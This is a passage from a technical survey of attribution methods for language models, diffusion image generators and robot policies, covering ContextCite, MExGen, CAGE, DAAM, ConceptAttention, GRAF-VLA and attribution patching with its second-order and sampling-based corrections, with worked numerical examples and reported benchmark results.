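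- Attention multiplies weights by values, and each of the two factors receives half the relevance of their product. Gradient times input would count the product twice. For 0.5 · 4 = 2, it gives 2 to each factor, or 4 in total.
- Normalization layers pass relevance on unchanged. They rescale their input to a standard size, so doubling every input makes no difference, and the scores from gradient times input add up to almost zero.
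- Activation functions with one input and one output also pass on all their relevance.
- The softmax inside attention uses a linear approximation, whose constant term absorbs part of the relevance. The token scores therefore need not add up exactly to the target score.

Achtibat and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters by replacing tokens in order of their scores, once from highest to lowest and once from lowest to highest. The table shows the area between the two resulting curves of the model's confidence. A larger area is better.

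| Method | Film reviews | Next word in Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |
| attention weights combined with gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| random order | −0.01 | −0.07 |

Gradient times input did barely better than chance here but came close to the best method in the Jacobian Scopes experiments. The two tests used different models, and one removed at most a fifth of the tokens, so neither shows how well the method works in general. SmoothGrad's negative score means the tokens it ranked lowest mattered more than those it ranked highest. Its averaging over noisy copies of the input evidently does not carry over easily from pixels to word embeddings.

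### Removing parts of the prompt

Perturbation methods suit long contexts because a user often wants to know which passage mattered, and removing a whole passage usually leaves readable text. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced, works as follows:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Make a number of copies of the context, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
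3. For each copy, compute the probability p that the model would write the original answer, and convert it to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present, and use its coefficients as the scores.

The log-odds help because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a linear model's predictions have no limit. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explained an answer about Antarctic weather from a context of 98 sentences with only 32 copies. An ordinary linear fit would need at least 99, but ContextCite uses LASSO, which penalizes large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. This works if few sentences matter, which was often the case in the news summaries and question-answering tasks that the researchers examined, but that assumption is riskier for an answer that draws a little on every sentence.

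Random removal also works better than one-at-a-time deletion when two sentences state the same fact. Deleting one sentence at a time can miss both, as it did in the capped sum. About a quarter of ContextCite's copies lack both sentences, so the fit can reflect their joint effect.

ContextCite is meant to find sentences that caused a statement, whether or not they support it. If a model misreads a date, the sentence with the date should score high even though it contradicts the answer. If the model answers from what it learned in training, no sentence should score high. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the method to catch malicious instructions hidden in a context, and the hidden instruction received the top score more than 95% of the time. With 32 copies, ContextCite also matched or beat attention weights, gradient lengths and one-at-a-time removal on three datasets and two models. Attention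 weights came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. The tests deleted sentences, which favours methods that learn from deletions.

Deleting single words is harder to justify, since the remaining text may be ungrammatical. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, treat the word as unknown instead. Their score is

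log [ P(answer given the prompt) / P(answer given the prompt with one token unknown) ]

The lower probability is an average over every token that could fill the gap, weighted by the probability the model gives that token there. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.9 after "The capital of France is". If "France" has a 10% chance of filling the gap and "Paris" has zero probability with any other filler, the average is 0.09. The score for "France" is then ln(0.9/0.09), or about 2.3. A language model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so the weights require Bayes' rule to include how well each filler fits the words after the gap. An exact average covers the whole vocabulary, so it takes far more computation than a deletion.

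All these scores require the model's probabilities. MExGen, from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, also works when a service returns only text, because its target score can be the similarity between the new answer and the original one. In their example, a model is given a short biography of Beyoncé and asked where she was born, and it answers "She was born and raised in Houston". Without the relevant sentence, the model replies that the context does not contain the answer, and the similarity is 0.01. Without the words "and raised", it replies "She was born in Houston", and the similarity is 0.4. That reply answers the question just as well, so the choice of similarity measure affects which words seem important.

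To limit the number of runs, MExGen first scores whole sentences and then splits only the most important ones into phrases and words. For a text with 50 sentences of 20 words each, removing each word in turn takes 1,001 runs, including one for the full text. Removing each sentence in turn, and then each word of the top two sentences, takes 91. However, a sentence that scores low in the first round is never split, even if it contains a decisive word that another sentence repeats.

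MExGen can remove units one at a time, or use fast versions of Shapley values or LIME. The LIME version, called C-LIME like the unrelated Gaussian method described earlier, removes only a few units at once, so its altered prompts stay closer to the original than ContextCite's do. It uses about five or ten runs per unit. Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that MExGen's scores predicted the effects of removing text better than a model's own account of which parts it had used, even for a strong model such as DeepSeek-V3. Some of the text-only similarity measures gave scores close to those from log-probabilities.

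### Influence through the model's own words

Models often write out intermediate steps before they answer. If the last sentence depends mainly on an earlier step, its direct links to the prompt can be weak even though the step came from the prompt. Keeping the earlier text fixed hides this indirect route. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, developed CAGE to follow it:

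1. Use any attribution method to score how much each generated sentence depends on the prompt and on every earlier generated sentence.
2. Set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest so that each sentence's scores add up to 1.
3. For the sentence to explain, pass the credit of each earlier generated sentence on to that sentence's own sources, until all of it has reached the prompt.

Suppose a prompt has two sentences, A and B. The model writes an intermediate step that depends 75% on A and 25% on B, and then an answer that depends 10% on A, 30% on B and 60% on the step. Direct links alone give B three times as much credit as A. CAGE also counts influence through the step, which raises A's credit to 0.10 + 0.60 · 0.75 = 0.55 and B's to 0.30 + 0.60 · 0.25 = 0.45, so A ranks above B.

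Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct links alone, using five attribution methods and four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. In one test they inserted irrelevant sentences into maths problems and counted how many of the original sentences received a roughly equal share of the credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average and 134% at most. This measure assumes that all the original sentences matter about equally, which favours a method that spreads credit along many routes. The deletion tests are stronger evidence, and CAGE did better in every one reported, with average gains of 11% on two datasets of facts and questions and 16% on the maths problems.

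The rescaling removes negative scores, so an instruction that made the model's wording less likely disappears from the attribution. It also makes each generated sentence's remaining scores add up to 1, however small they were, so a sentence that hardly depended on anything still passes its full credit back to earlier text. Walker and Ewetz kept both rules because the results were worse without them and because negative scores can cancel or grow erratically along a chain. They present CAGE as a simplified model of influence, not as a description of the network's internal computation.

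### Explaining a wrong answer

A user debugging a model often wants to know why it wrote one word instead of another. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the logit of the wrong token minus the logit of a correct alternative as the target score. The subtraction removes anything that raises both logits equally. Using log-probabilities instead of logits would give the same score, because the difference between the two tokens is the same in both.

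Tan and colleagues collected failures of small Qwen3 models on tests of instruction following, mathematics, programming and agent tasks. For each failure, four language models proposed the first wrong token, and people checked the proposals. The researchers then looked for a replacement token that would have led to a correct answer. They found a clear pair of wrong and replacement tokens in only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the test, so their results apply to errors that can be traced to a single token.

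One prompt asked for a Japanese travel plan in the style of Shakespeare, without commas. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. AttnLRP showed that the word "commas" in the prompt did not count against the comma in this model, but clearly did in a model with 4 billion parameters. Too little weight on a relevant token was the most common pattern in all four tests. Too much weight on an irrelevant token was also frequent in programming and agent tasks. These labels depend on how the researchers interpreted the attribution maps. For the programming failures, two researchers initially agreed in 47% of cases on whether the map explained the error, and in 88% after discussing the categories.

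The team also compared attribution methods on 60 failures by masking the highest-scoring tokens until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. This took an average of 1.7 masked tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with an older version of LRP and 3.7 with the plain gradient. Only the gradient ever failed to change the first choice, in about 3% of cases. In the travel plan, the gradient highlighted "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while both versions of LRP highlighted "not allowed" and "commas". The gradient may have done worse partly because its length does not show whether a token supports or opposes the wrong word. The test also counts any change of the first choice as a success, even if the new word is wrong too.

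For three of the tests, the scores of the input tokens explained most of the failures that Tan and colleagues analysed. Errors in mathematics were harder to explain. In one case, the model correctly began the value of 1.0175 to the power of 20 as 1.4, but wrote 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. Every digit in the expression affects the result, so token scores cannot show where the calculation went wrong. Tan and colleagues suggest that explaining such errors may require tracing individual neurons.

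## Which words shaped which parts of a generated image?

A text-to-image diffusion model that draws "a red cup beside a blue book" should use "red" for the cup and "blue" for the book. If the book comes out purple, a user may want to know whether "red" affected it. A complete answer would include a score for each word's effect on each region of the image at each denoising step. Stable Diffusion represents a 512 by 512 pixel image on a compressed grid of 64 by 64 positions, so the seven words in this prompt would have 860,160 scores over 30 steps. Most methods therefore either add up the scores across steps, which leaves one heat map per word, or look at one step at a time.

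### Collecting attention maps

The prompt influences the image through cross-attention layers. A text encoder turns each token into a vector. At every grid position, the layer compares the image's vector with each token's vector and converts the results into weights that add up to 1 over the tokens. It then updates the position with a weighted sum of further vectors computed from the tokens, called values:

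update at position p = Σₖ weight(p, k) · value(k)

Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, turned these weights into one map per word. Their method, diffusion attentive attribution maps (DAAM), works as follows:

1. While the model generates an image, record the word's weight at every position, for every head, layer and denoising step.
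2. Enlarge each of these small maps to the size of the image, because the layers work on grids of different sizes.
3. Add up the enlarged maps.
4. If a yes-or-no map is needed, keep the pixels that reach a set fraction, such as 0.4, of the map's highest value.

The first version of Stable Diffusion has 128 cross-attention heads, so 30 steps produce 3,840 small maps per word. The maps require no extra passes, because the model already computes the attention weights when it generates the image.

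Tang and colleagues tested whether the map for a noun covered the right object. They outlined objects in generated images by hand and measured intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the map and the outline divided by the area covered by either. On 100 images generated from ordinary captions, DAAM averaged 64.8% for 80 common kinds of object. The best program trained to outline those objects scored 84.0%, and a map covering the entire image scored 20.4%. Human raters judged maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives to be roughly "good", and maps for numerals and adverbs to be closer to "fair". These ratings measure plausibility, because raters cannot see whether a word caused anything in the highlighted area.

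The same approach works when the input is an image. *I2AM* (Park and Jang, 2024) maps attention in both directions between a reference image, such as a photo of a shirt, and a generated image of someone wearing it.

### Choosing the heads

DAAM weights every attention head equally, although some heads respond mainly to particular kinds of concept. In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) ranked the heads by how often each gave words for animals more attention than words for 33 other concepts. On 100 generated pictures of animals, averaging only the top 30 heads raised the mean IoU from DAAM's 75.4% to 77.7%, while averaging the 30 lowest-ranked heads gave 61.7%.

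The gain depends on the number of heads used. At the same threshold of 0.4, using 20 heads gave 70.0% and using 40 gave 74.1%, both worse than DAAM. The researchers chose 30 heads using the same pictures on which they measured the gain, so part of the improvement may be luck. The poor result for the lowest-ranked heads is stronger evidence that heads differ.

Selecting heads may be more useful for diagnosing mistakes. The model drew both an animal and a computer mouse for the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", and DAAM's map for "mouse" highlighted both. The heads for animals highlighted only the animal, and the heads for electronics highlighted only the device, which suggests the model used both meanings of the word.

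### Maps from diffusion transformers

Newer generators such as Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 are diffusion transformers. Their prompt tokens and image patches attend to one another in shared layers, so the prompt's vectors also change from layer to layer. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) adds tokens for concepts such as "cup" or "sky". These tokens attend to the image patches, but the patches don't attend to them, so the image stays the same. A map for each concept shows how closely each patch's attention output, the weighted sum of values it receives, matches the concept token's output.

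On a standard set of photographs, ConceptAttention's maps reached a mean IoU of 71.0%, compared with 59.9% for Flux's raw attention weights and 64.6% for DAAM on Stable Diffusion XL. The maps locate objects well, but they don't measure a word's influence on the image, because the tokens used to compute them cannot affect it. A map for "cup" shows where the model detects a cup, which may differ from the area that the word "cup" shaped.

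### Why attention is not influence

An attention weight is the factor that multiplies a word's value in a layer's update, not a derivative or a measured effect. Suppose that at one grid position, "a" has a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0.1, while "red" has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 3. The update is 0.08 + 0.6 = 0.68, so "red" contributes most of it with a fifth of the attention. Deleting "red" would shift all the attention to "a" and lower the update to 0.1. Deleting "a" would raise it to 3, so a word can also matter by drawing attention away from others. Later layers may then amplify the update or not use it.

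*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews evidence that attention correlates only weakly with gradient-based importance. Removing tokens with high attention often changed little, while removing tokens with low attention sometimes caused catastrophic failures.

The text encoder also complicates attribution because it mixes information between tokens before the image model receives them. *Follow the Flow* (2025) tests this by replacing the vectors of some tokens with padding and generating an image from the rest. When the encoder split "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", only the vector for "lic" represented the bird. Similarly, the vector for "cup" may already contain the colour red, in which case the colour would reach the image through "cup" and the map for "red" would miss it.

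DAAM's yes-or-no maps also highlight some part of the image for every word, because the threshold is relative to the word's own maximum. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) avoids this with a model designed so that the explanation approximately reconstructs the image. When that model failed to draw a requested shark, the word "shark" received only 0.18% of the relevance. However, this method needs a specially built generator.

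To check an attention map, one has to change the word and see whether the image changes where the map is bright.

### Changing a word under fixed noise

The random seed sets the starting noise, which strongly affects the image. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) reports that choosing seeds by the attention the main nouns received was enough to produce better images on every measure than random seeds did. If two images differ in both a word and the seed, comparing them cannot separate the two effects.

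Suppose the redness of a region varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 10, and the word "red" increases it by 2. With independent seeds, the difference between two images has a standard deviation of about 14, so it takes 800 pairs to bring the standard error down to 0.5. If both images use the same seed, the seed's contribution cancels, and a single pair shows the difference of 2. A word's effect usually varies between seeds, so it still takes several pairs. Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, used 16 shared seeds per prompt to compare the attention maps of different words, subtracting within each seed before averaging. If the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, both runs must share that noise too.

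Changing one word of a prompt can rearrange the whole image, even with identical noise. In a prompt about a cup and a book, replacing "red" with "green" alters the model's prediction at the first step, when the image is almost pure noise and the cup has no fixed place yet. Every later step builds on the altered result, so the cup may end up on the other side of the book. Subtracting one image from the other would then highlight both cups and everything else that moved. Tang and colleagues decided against perturbation because even minor changes produced very different images in their pilot experiments.

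One remedy is to reuse the attention maps from the original prompt, which largely preserves the layout. Tang and colleagues did this for a prompt about a rusty shovel in a clean shed. When they replaced "rusty" with "wooden", the shed became wooden too. Both images used the same attention maps, so no one could have predicted from the maps alone how the shed would change. The map for "rusty" extended well beyond the shovel, which fits the word's broad effect. A test that compares maps with object outlines would count that spread as an error.

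Another method, used in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025), is to switch prompts at a chosen denoising step and record whether the new concept appears in the finished image. Repeating this at different steps shows when a word can still take effect, which a map summed over all steps cannot show.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, avoid the rearrangement by never generating a second image. They add noise to an existing image and have the model predict that noise twice, with the full prompt and without the word. The score of pixel j is

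½ ∫ E[(prediction with the word − prediction without it)ⱼ²] dα

where the average runs over random noise and the integral over noise levels α. Nothing can move between the two predictions, because both start from the same noisy image. For an ideal denoiser, the average total over images and prompts equals the information that the word adds to the rest of the prompt. The score can therefore be low for "red" in "a ripe red tomato", where the other words already imply the colour. It also cannot show the direction of an effect, because squares are never negative.

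Kong and colleagues illustrate the method by editing two photographs, changing a word in the caption each time. One edit changed the picture and the other had little effect. Their score matched both outcomes, but the attention maps did not. These examples show that a word can have a bright attention map and still have little effect on the image, though two pictures are too few to show how often this happens.

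### Gradients and masks at a single step

*Explaining Generative Diffusion Models via Visual Analysis for Interpretable Decision-Making Process* (Park, Ju and Lee, 2024) introduced DF-CAM and DF-RISE, which are versions of Grad-CAM and RISE for diffusion models. DF-CAM sums all the network's output values at one denoising step to get its target score, then builds the heat map from a layer's feature maps as Grad-CAM does. Working on one step takes less memory than differentiating through the whole sampler, but the heat map doesn't show how later steps use the result.

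DF-RISE masks random positions in the noisy compressed image and runs the network on each masked copy. It compares the structure of each output with that of the output from the unmasked image, ignoring brightness and contrast. A position scores high if the output stays similar when that position is visible.

Park, Ju and Lee tested the maps on images from 1,000 captions. They deleted or restored positions in order of their scores and measured the distance from the original image. Deleting important positions should increase the distance quickly, and restoring them should reduce it quickly.

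| | Deletion (higher is better) | Insertion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DF-RISE | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| DF-CAM | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| random order | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The paper's caption reverses these directions, which would make LIME the best method on both tests. The directions above are consistent with a distance measure and with the paper's conclusions.

Neither method gives a map for an individual word, because the prompt stays fixed and the target covers the entire output. Summing the outputs also lets opposite effects cancel. A gradient for "red" needs a more specific target, such as the redness of the cup in the model's current estimate of the finished image. One backward pass then shows how sensitive that redness is to each number in the vector for "red".

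Mapping a word's effect on every pixel with gradients would take one backward pass per pixel, so Tang and colleagues considered them impractical. Forward-mode differentiation is much faster because it computes, in a single pass, how every pixel responds when the vector for "red" moves in one chosen direction, such as toward "green".

### One prompt, three routes

For "a red cup beside a blue book", the three routes answer different questions about "red".

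| Route | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| add up the attention weights for "red" | where the model used that token's vector | colour that arrives through "cup", and whether the image would change |
| differentiate a region's colour with respect to the vector for "red" | the direction and rate of a small change | the effect of replacing the whole word |
| replace "red" with "green" and keep the noise | the actual change in the finished image | which pixels the word controls, if the objects move |

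If the book is purple and the map for "red" covers it, the word may have affected the book as well as the cup. One way to test this is to generate several pairs of images, with "red" in one prompt and "green" in the other, using the same noise within each pair. If the book's tint changes consistently with the word, "red" does affect the book. As with any baseline, the choice of replacement matters, because deleting "red" leaves the colour unspecified, while "green" specifies a different one.

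### Gradient-weighted attention in a robot

Attention can also be combined with gradients. Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026) do this in *GRAF-VLA*, a method for robot models that generate movements by denoising. It multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the target score with respect to that weight, drops negative products, and combines the rest over heads, layers and denoising steps. They applied it to Evo-1, which uses camera images, a written instruction and the robot's state to refine 50 noisy actions over 32 steps.

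The target is the sum of the squared action outputs over all steps, so it reflects their size but not their direction. GRAF-VLA needs only one backward pass because it cuts the gradient's path between successive steps. The scores therefore omit any influence that passes through the partly denoised actions.

Agrawal and colleagues hid patches of the camera image, or kept only some of them, and let simulated robots act on the result. All methods started from the same noise. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on two benchmarks. The attention baseline averages raw weights in the early layers.

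| | Random patches | Attention only | GRAF-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, top 10% hidden (lower is better) | 65.8 | 35.4 | 18.8 |
| Meta-World, only top 30% kept (higher is better) | 12.6 | 22.8 | 47.8 |
| LIBERO, top 10% hidden (lower is better) | 84.5 | 41.5 | 59.5 |
| LIBERO, only top 30% kept (higher is better) | 4.8 | 56.0 | 37.0 |

Both methods found patches that mattered, but gradient weighting helped only on Meta-World in these comparisons, though on LIBERO it did better than attention alone when 70% of the patches remained (86.0% against 80.8%). Agrawal and colleagues tuned GRAF-VLA's settings for each benchmark but kept the baseline's published settings, which may have favoured their method.

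GRAF-VLA scores words and image regions separately, so its maps do not show which word goes with which region. At the start of one task, "put the bowl on the plate", the highest-scoring word was "bowl", but the image map mostly highlighted a bottle.

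## How close does a gradient estimate come to the measured effect of an internal change?

Attribution scores for pixels and words are hard to check because people disagree about what removing a pixel or a word should mean. Scores for a network's internal activations are easier to check. Researchers can replace one activation with the value it takes on another real input and measure how the target score changes. A gradient can estimate the same change without the replacement, so researchers can compare the estimate directly with the measurement.

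### Activation patching

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". If "John gave" becomes "Mary gave", it should continue with "John". Activation patching tests whether a particular component, such as an attention head, helps the model pick the right name:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the component's activation each time.
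2. Run the model on the first prompt again, but overwrite the component's activation with the one from the second prompt. Later layers compute their values from the new activation.
3. Record the change in the target score, for example the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

If the score falls from 3 to 1, the effect is −2, and the component carried information that favoured "Mary".

The swap can also go the other way, from the first prompt into the second. According to *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), patching from the second prompt into the first tests whether an activation is necessary for the original answer, and patching from the first into the second tests whether it is sufficient to restore that answer. The results can differ, for example when two heads each supply enough evidence on their own, like the features of the capped sum. Replacing either head's activation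 in the first run then changes nothing, but patching either head's original activation into the second run restores the whole score.

The number of forward passes grows quickly because each component has to be tested separately at every token position. For a 1,024-token prompt, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron positions in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

### The first-order estimate

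Let f(a) be the target score as a function of one component's activation a, with the rest of the first prompt fixed. The second prompt changes the activation by δ, so the measured effect is f(a + δ) − f(a). The first-order Taylor expansion is

f(a + δ) ≈ f(a) + ∇f(a) · δ

Subtracting f(a) leaves ∇f(a) · δ, the estimate used in attribution patching. If an activation moves from (1, 2) to (3, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, −1), the estimated effect is 0.5 · 2 + (−1) · (−1) = 2. Two forward passes give δ for every component and one backward pass gives every gradient, so three passes are enough to estimate the effect of every component in the network.

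Kramár and colleagues use the estimates as a filter and then patch the components that rank highest. Patching quickly shows when one of these components has no real effect. Underestimating a component with a large effect is a more serious error, because the component will rank too low to be patched.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues traced many such misses to saturated attention. A head computes its attention weights from vectors called queries and keys. When only one key changes, the weight on that token follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. If the input to the sigmoid drops from 6 to −2, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. The gradient estimate multiplies the slope at 6, which is only 0.0025, by the input change of −8. The result is −0.02, about 45 times too small.

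To fix this, they compute the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less computation than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the target score by 1.00 directly but lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. To counter such cancellation, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass for each layer with the gradient through that layer set to zero, then average the absolute estimates. In a 24-layer model, this raises the estimate in the example to about 0.05. The method takes up to one extra backward pass per layer. It helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the effects seldom cancel in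 the same way on every prompt.

AtP\* combines the two remedies. In tests on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the most important components with fewer passes than search methods without gradients, and AtP\* usually improved on it. Kramár and colleagues tested whether the estimates ranked components correctly but did not test whether their sizes were accurate. They expect the method to work better for single neurons and heads than for whole layers, since larger components respond less linearly.

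### Normalization and larger components

The effects of patching large components can be hard to estimate with gradients because of normalization layers, which divide a vector by roughly its length. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5, so its first coordinate after normalization is 0.6. If that coordinate is the target score and patching reverses the vector to (−3, −4), the score becomes −0.6, so the effect is −1.2. The gradient estimate is 0 because a small step along the vector's own direction changes only its length, which normalization removes. Treating the length as a constant 5 when computing the gradient gives −6/5 = −1.2, the correct effect.

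*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) combines this rule with others from layer-wise relevance propagation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the resulting method as attribution patching through a replacement model, which computes the same outputs but has a different backward pass. Jafari and colleagues compared estimated and measured effects on 100 pairs of name-swapping prompts. For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's MLPs (the blocks of neurons that follow attention in each layer), the correlation was 0.006 with ordinary gradients and 0.956 with the modified rules. The test does not show how much of this gain came from the normalization rule. A high correlation is also little evidence that the estimates are the right size, since estimates all half as large as the measured effects would correlate perfectly.

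### The error as curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of the first-order estimate as the next term of the Taylor expansion plus a remainder:

measured effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the target score with respect to the activation. The quadratic term describes how the slope changes along δ. Adding it to the estimate leaves the remainder, which is at most proportional to the cube of δ's length if the function is smooth enough.

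The software can compute the correction without building the matrix H. It computes the gradient g in one backward pass, forms the number g · δ, and differentiates that number in a second backward pass. The result is the Hessian-vector product Hδ, and multiplying it by δ/2 gives the correction.

The single-variable function f(a) = 1 − e^(−a) illustrates when a gradient estimate is accurate. It rises steeply at first and then levels off. At a = 0, its slope is 1 and its second derivative is −1.

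| | a changes by 1 | a changes by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| measured effect | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| first-order estimate | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| with one correction | 0.50 | −1.50 |
| with five steps | 0.63 | 0.88 |

For the smaller change, the correction cuts the error from 0.37 to 0.13. For the larger one, it overshoots, giving an estimate with the wrong sign and increasing the error from 2.05 to 2.45. The multi-step version divides the change into K equal parts, computes a new gradient and correction at the start of each, and adds up the results. Each part's remainder shrinks with the cube of the part's length, and there are K parts, so the bound on the total error falls by a factor of K².

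Zhang and Wang argue that the curvature comes mainly from later layers, not from the patched component. For neurons, they found that the curvature of the target score was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. This comparison is weaker than it looks because it leaves out the slope of the later layers, which by the chain rule scales the effect of a neuron's own curvature on the target score.

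Their other results suggest that a neuron's activation function strongly affects the accuracy of the estimate. Patching a neuron just before or just after this function has the same true effect, but in Pythia-410M the estimate's typical error was 35% before the function and 4% after it. Kramár and colleagues had already recommended using the values after the function for this reason. The argument about later layers is more convincing for attention heads, whose outputs enter the rest of the network linearly.

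### Three outcomes

Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The table shows some of their results. In the factual recall task, the model completes a statement of fact, and the altered prompt has a random token in one position.

| Model and task | First-order estimate | One correction | Five steps |
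|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, name-swapping | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, name-swapping | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, name-swapping | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

In GPT-2, most of the gradient estimate's error comes from curvature that five steps can capture. One attention head in the fifth layer, which detects repeated words, had a measured effect of 0.765 but an estimated effect of 0.174. A single correction raised the estimate to 0.404. Among the model's 144 heads, this one ranked 7th by measured effect, 27th by the first estimate and 12th after the correction. A researcher who kept only the top 20 heads by estimated effect would have missed it without the correction.

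Pythia-410M follows the pattern in the right-hand column of the example. The name swap changes its activations so much that a quadratic curve fitted to the score at the starting point is no longer accurate at the end. Using five steps removes the error this adds, but the result is only slightly better than the uncorrected estimate. Adding a third-order term to the single step also failed here.

The error on factual recall is harder to explain. For a smooth function, enough small steps must recover the measured effect, by the same argument that makes Integrated Gradients complete. Going from one step to five should divide the bound on the remaining error by 25, but the error on Llama barely changed. Path averaging also stalled on Gemma-2-2B, where Integrated Gradients for each head separately reached 40.6%, almost the same as the five-step correction. This similarity between two different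 approximations suggests that smooth curvature does not cause the remaining error. The score may jump somewhere between the sampled points, or the estimates and the measurements may differ in some detail of the intervention. The published results do not distinguish between these explanations.

### Knowing when to distrust an estimate

Researchers who use attribution patching on a new model have no measured effects to compare with. Zhang and Wang therefore propose a reliability score, which is the size of the correction divided by the size of the first-order estimate:

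reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇f(a) · δ|

A high score means the estimate is less reliable. In the one-number example, the score is 0.5 for the smaller change and 1.5 for the larger. For the GPT-2 head that detects repeated words, it is 1.32, well above the suggested threshold of 0.3. In Pythia-410M, that threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and about two thirds of the flags were false alarms.

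Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the flagged components. On GPT-2, this gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute. But the score that flags components already includes the correction, so anyone who has computed it can correct every component once without further computation. The score is more useful for deciding where to use several steps or an exact measurement.

The amount of computation the correction needs depends on how the software groups components. On Pythia-410M, correcting all of them together raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. Zhang and Wang take each component's correction from one joint Hessian-vector product, which also includes interactions between components. Suppose the target score is the product of two activations that both change from 0 to 1. Changing either one alone has no effect, but the joint Hessian-vector product gives each a correction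 of 0.5. Excluding these interactions requires a separate Hessian-vector product for each component.

### A few exact measurements

Guided-AP corrects the estimates without second derivatives. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that many neurons' errors on the same prompt have the same sign, so a small sample can reveal an error that the others share. For one layer of Gemma-2-9B, with 14,336 neurons, the method works as follows:

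1. Compute the first-order estimate for every neuron.
2. Measure 64 neurons exactly, chosen at random in equal numbers from eight groups ranked by the size of their estimates.
3. Take the median error of these 64 and add it to the estimate of every unmeasured neuron.
4. Measure another 192 neurons, those with the largest remaining estimates, and use the exact values for them.

The median keeps a few extreme errors from distorting the correction. If five sampled errors are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 5, their median is 0.2 but their mean is 1.16.

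For the same running time, Guided-AP had a lower average error than measuring only the neurons with the largest estimates, by 17% for name-swapping, 20% for subject-verb agreement and 26% for factual recall. The median error has to come from a random sample of neurons. When Zhang and colleagues took it from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the shift made the results worse in eight of nine settings, because those neurons are not typical.

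A smaller comparison on 30 prompts per task included the other methods. The table gives the total error as a percentage of the total measured effect, and the run time in seconds per layer. The Hessian and path methods corrected only the 256 neurons with the largest estimates.

| Method | Name-swapping error | Seconds | Factual recall error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first-order estimate | 1.47 | 0.3 | 1.83 | 0.3 |
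| measuring the largest estimates | 1.29 | 2.6 | 1.73 | 1.3 |
| one Hessian-vector correction | 1.32 | 19 | 1.76 | 19 |
| five-step correction | 1.31 | 169 | 1.76 | 169 |
| Integrated Gradients, 8 points | 1.31 | 147 | 1.76 | 147 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95 | 2.7 | 1.23 | 1.3 |
| measuring every neuron | 0 | 125 | 0 | 53 |

The first-order estimates were already close, so Guided-AP had little error to correct. Most of that error was spread over thousands of neurons with small estimates, which explains why making the 256 largest estimates exact helped so little. Measuring all 14,336 neurons took less time than applying the five-step correction to 256 of them. For a single layer, plain activation patching may therefore be the better choice when accuracy matters more than speed.

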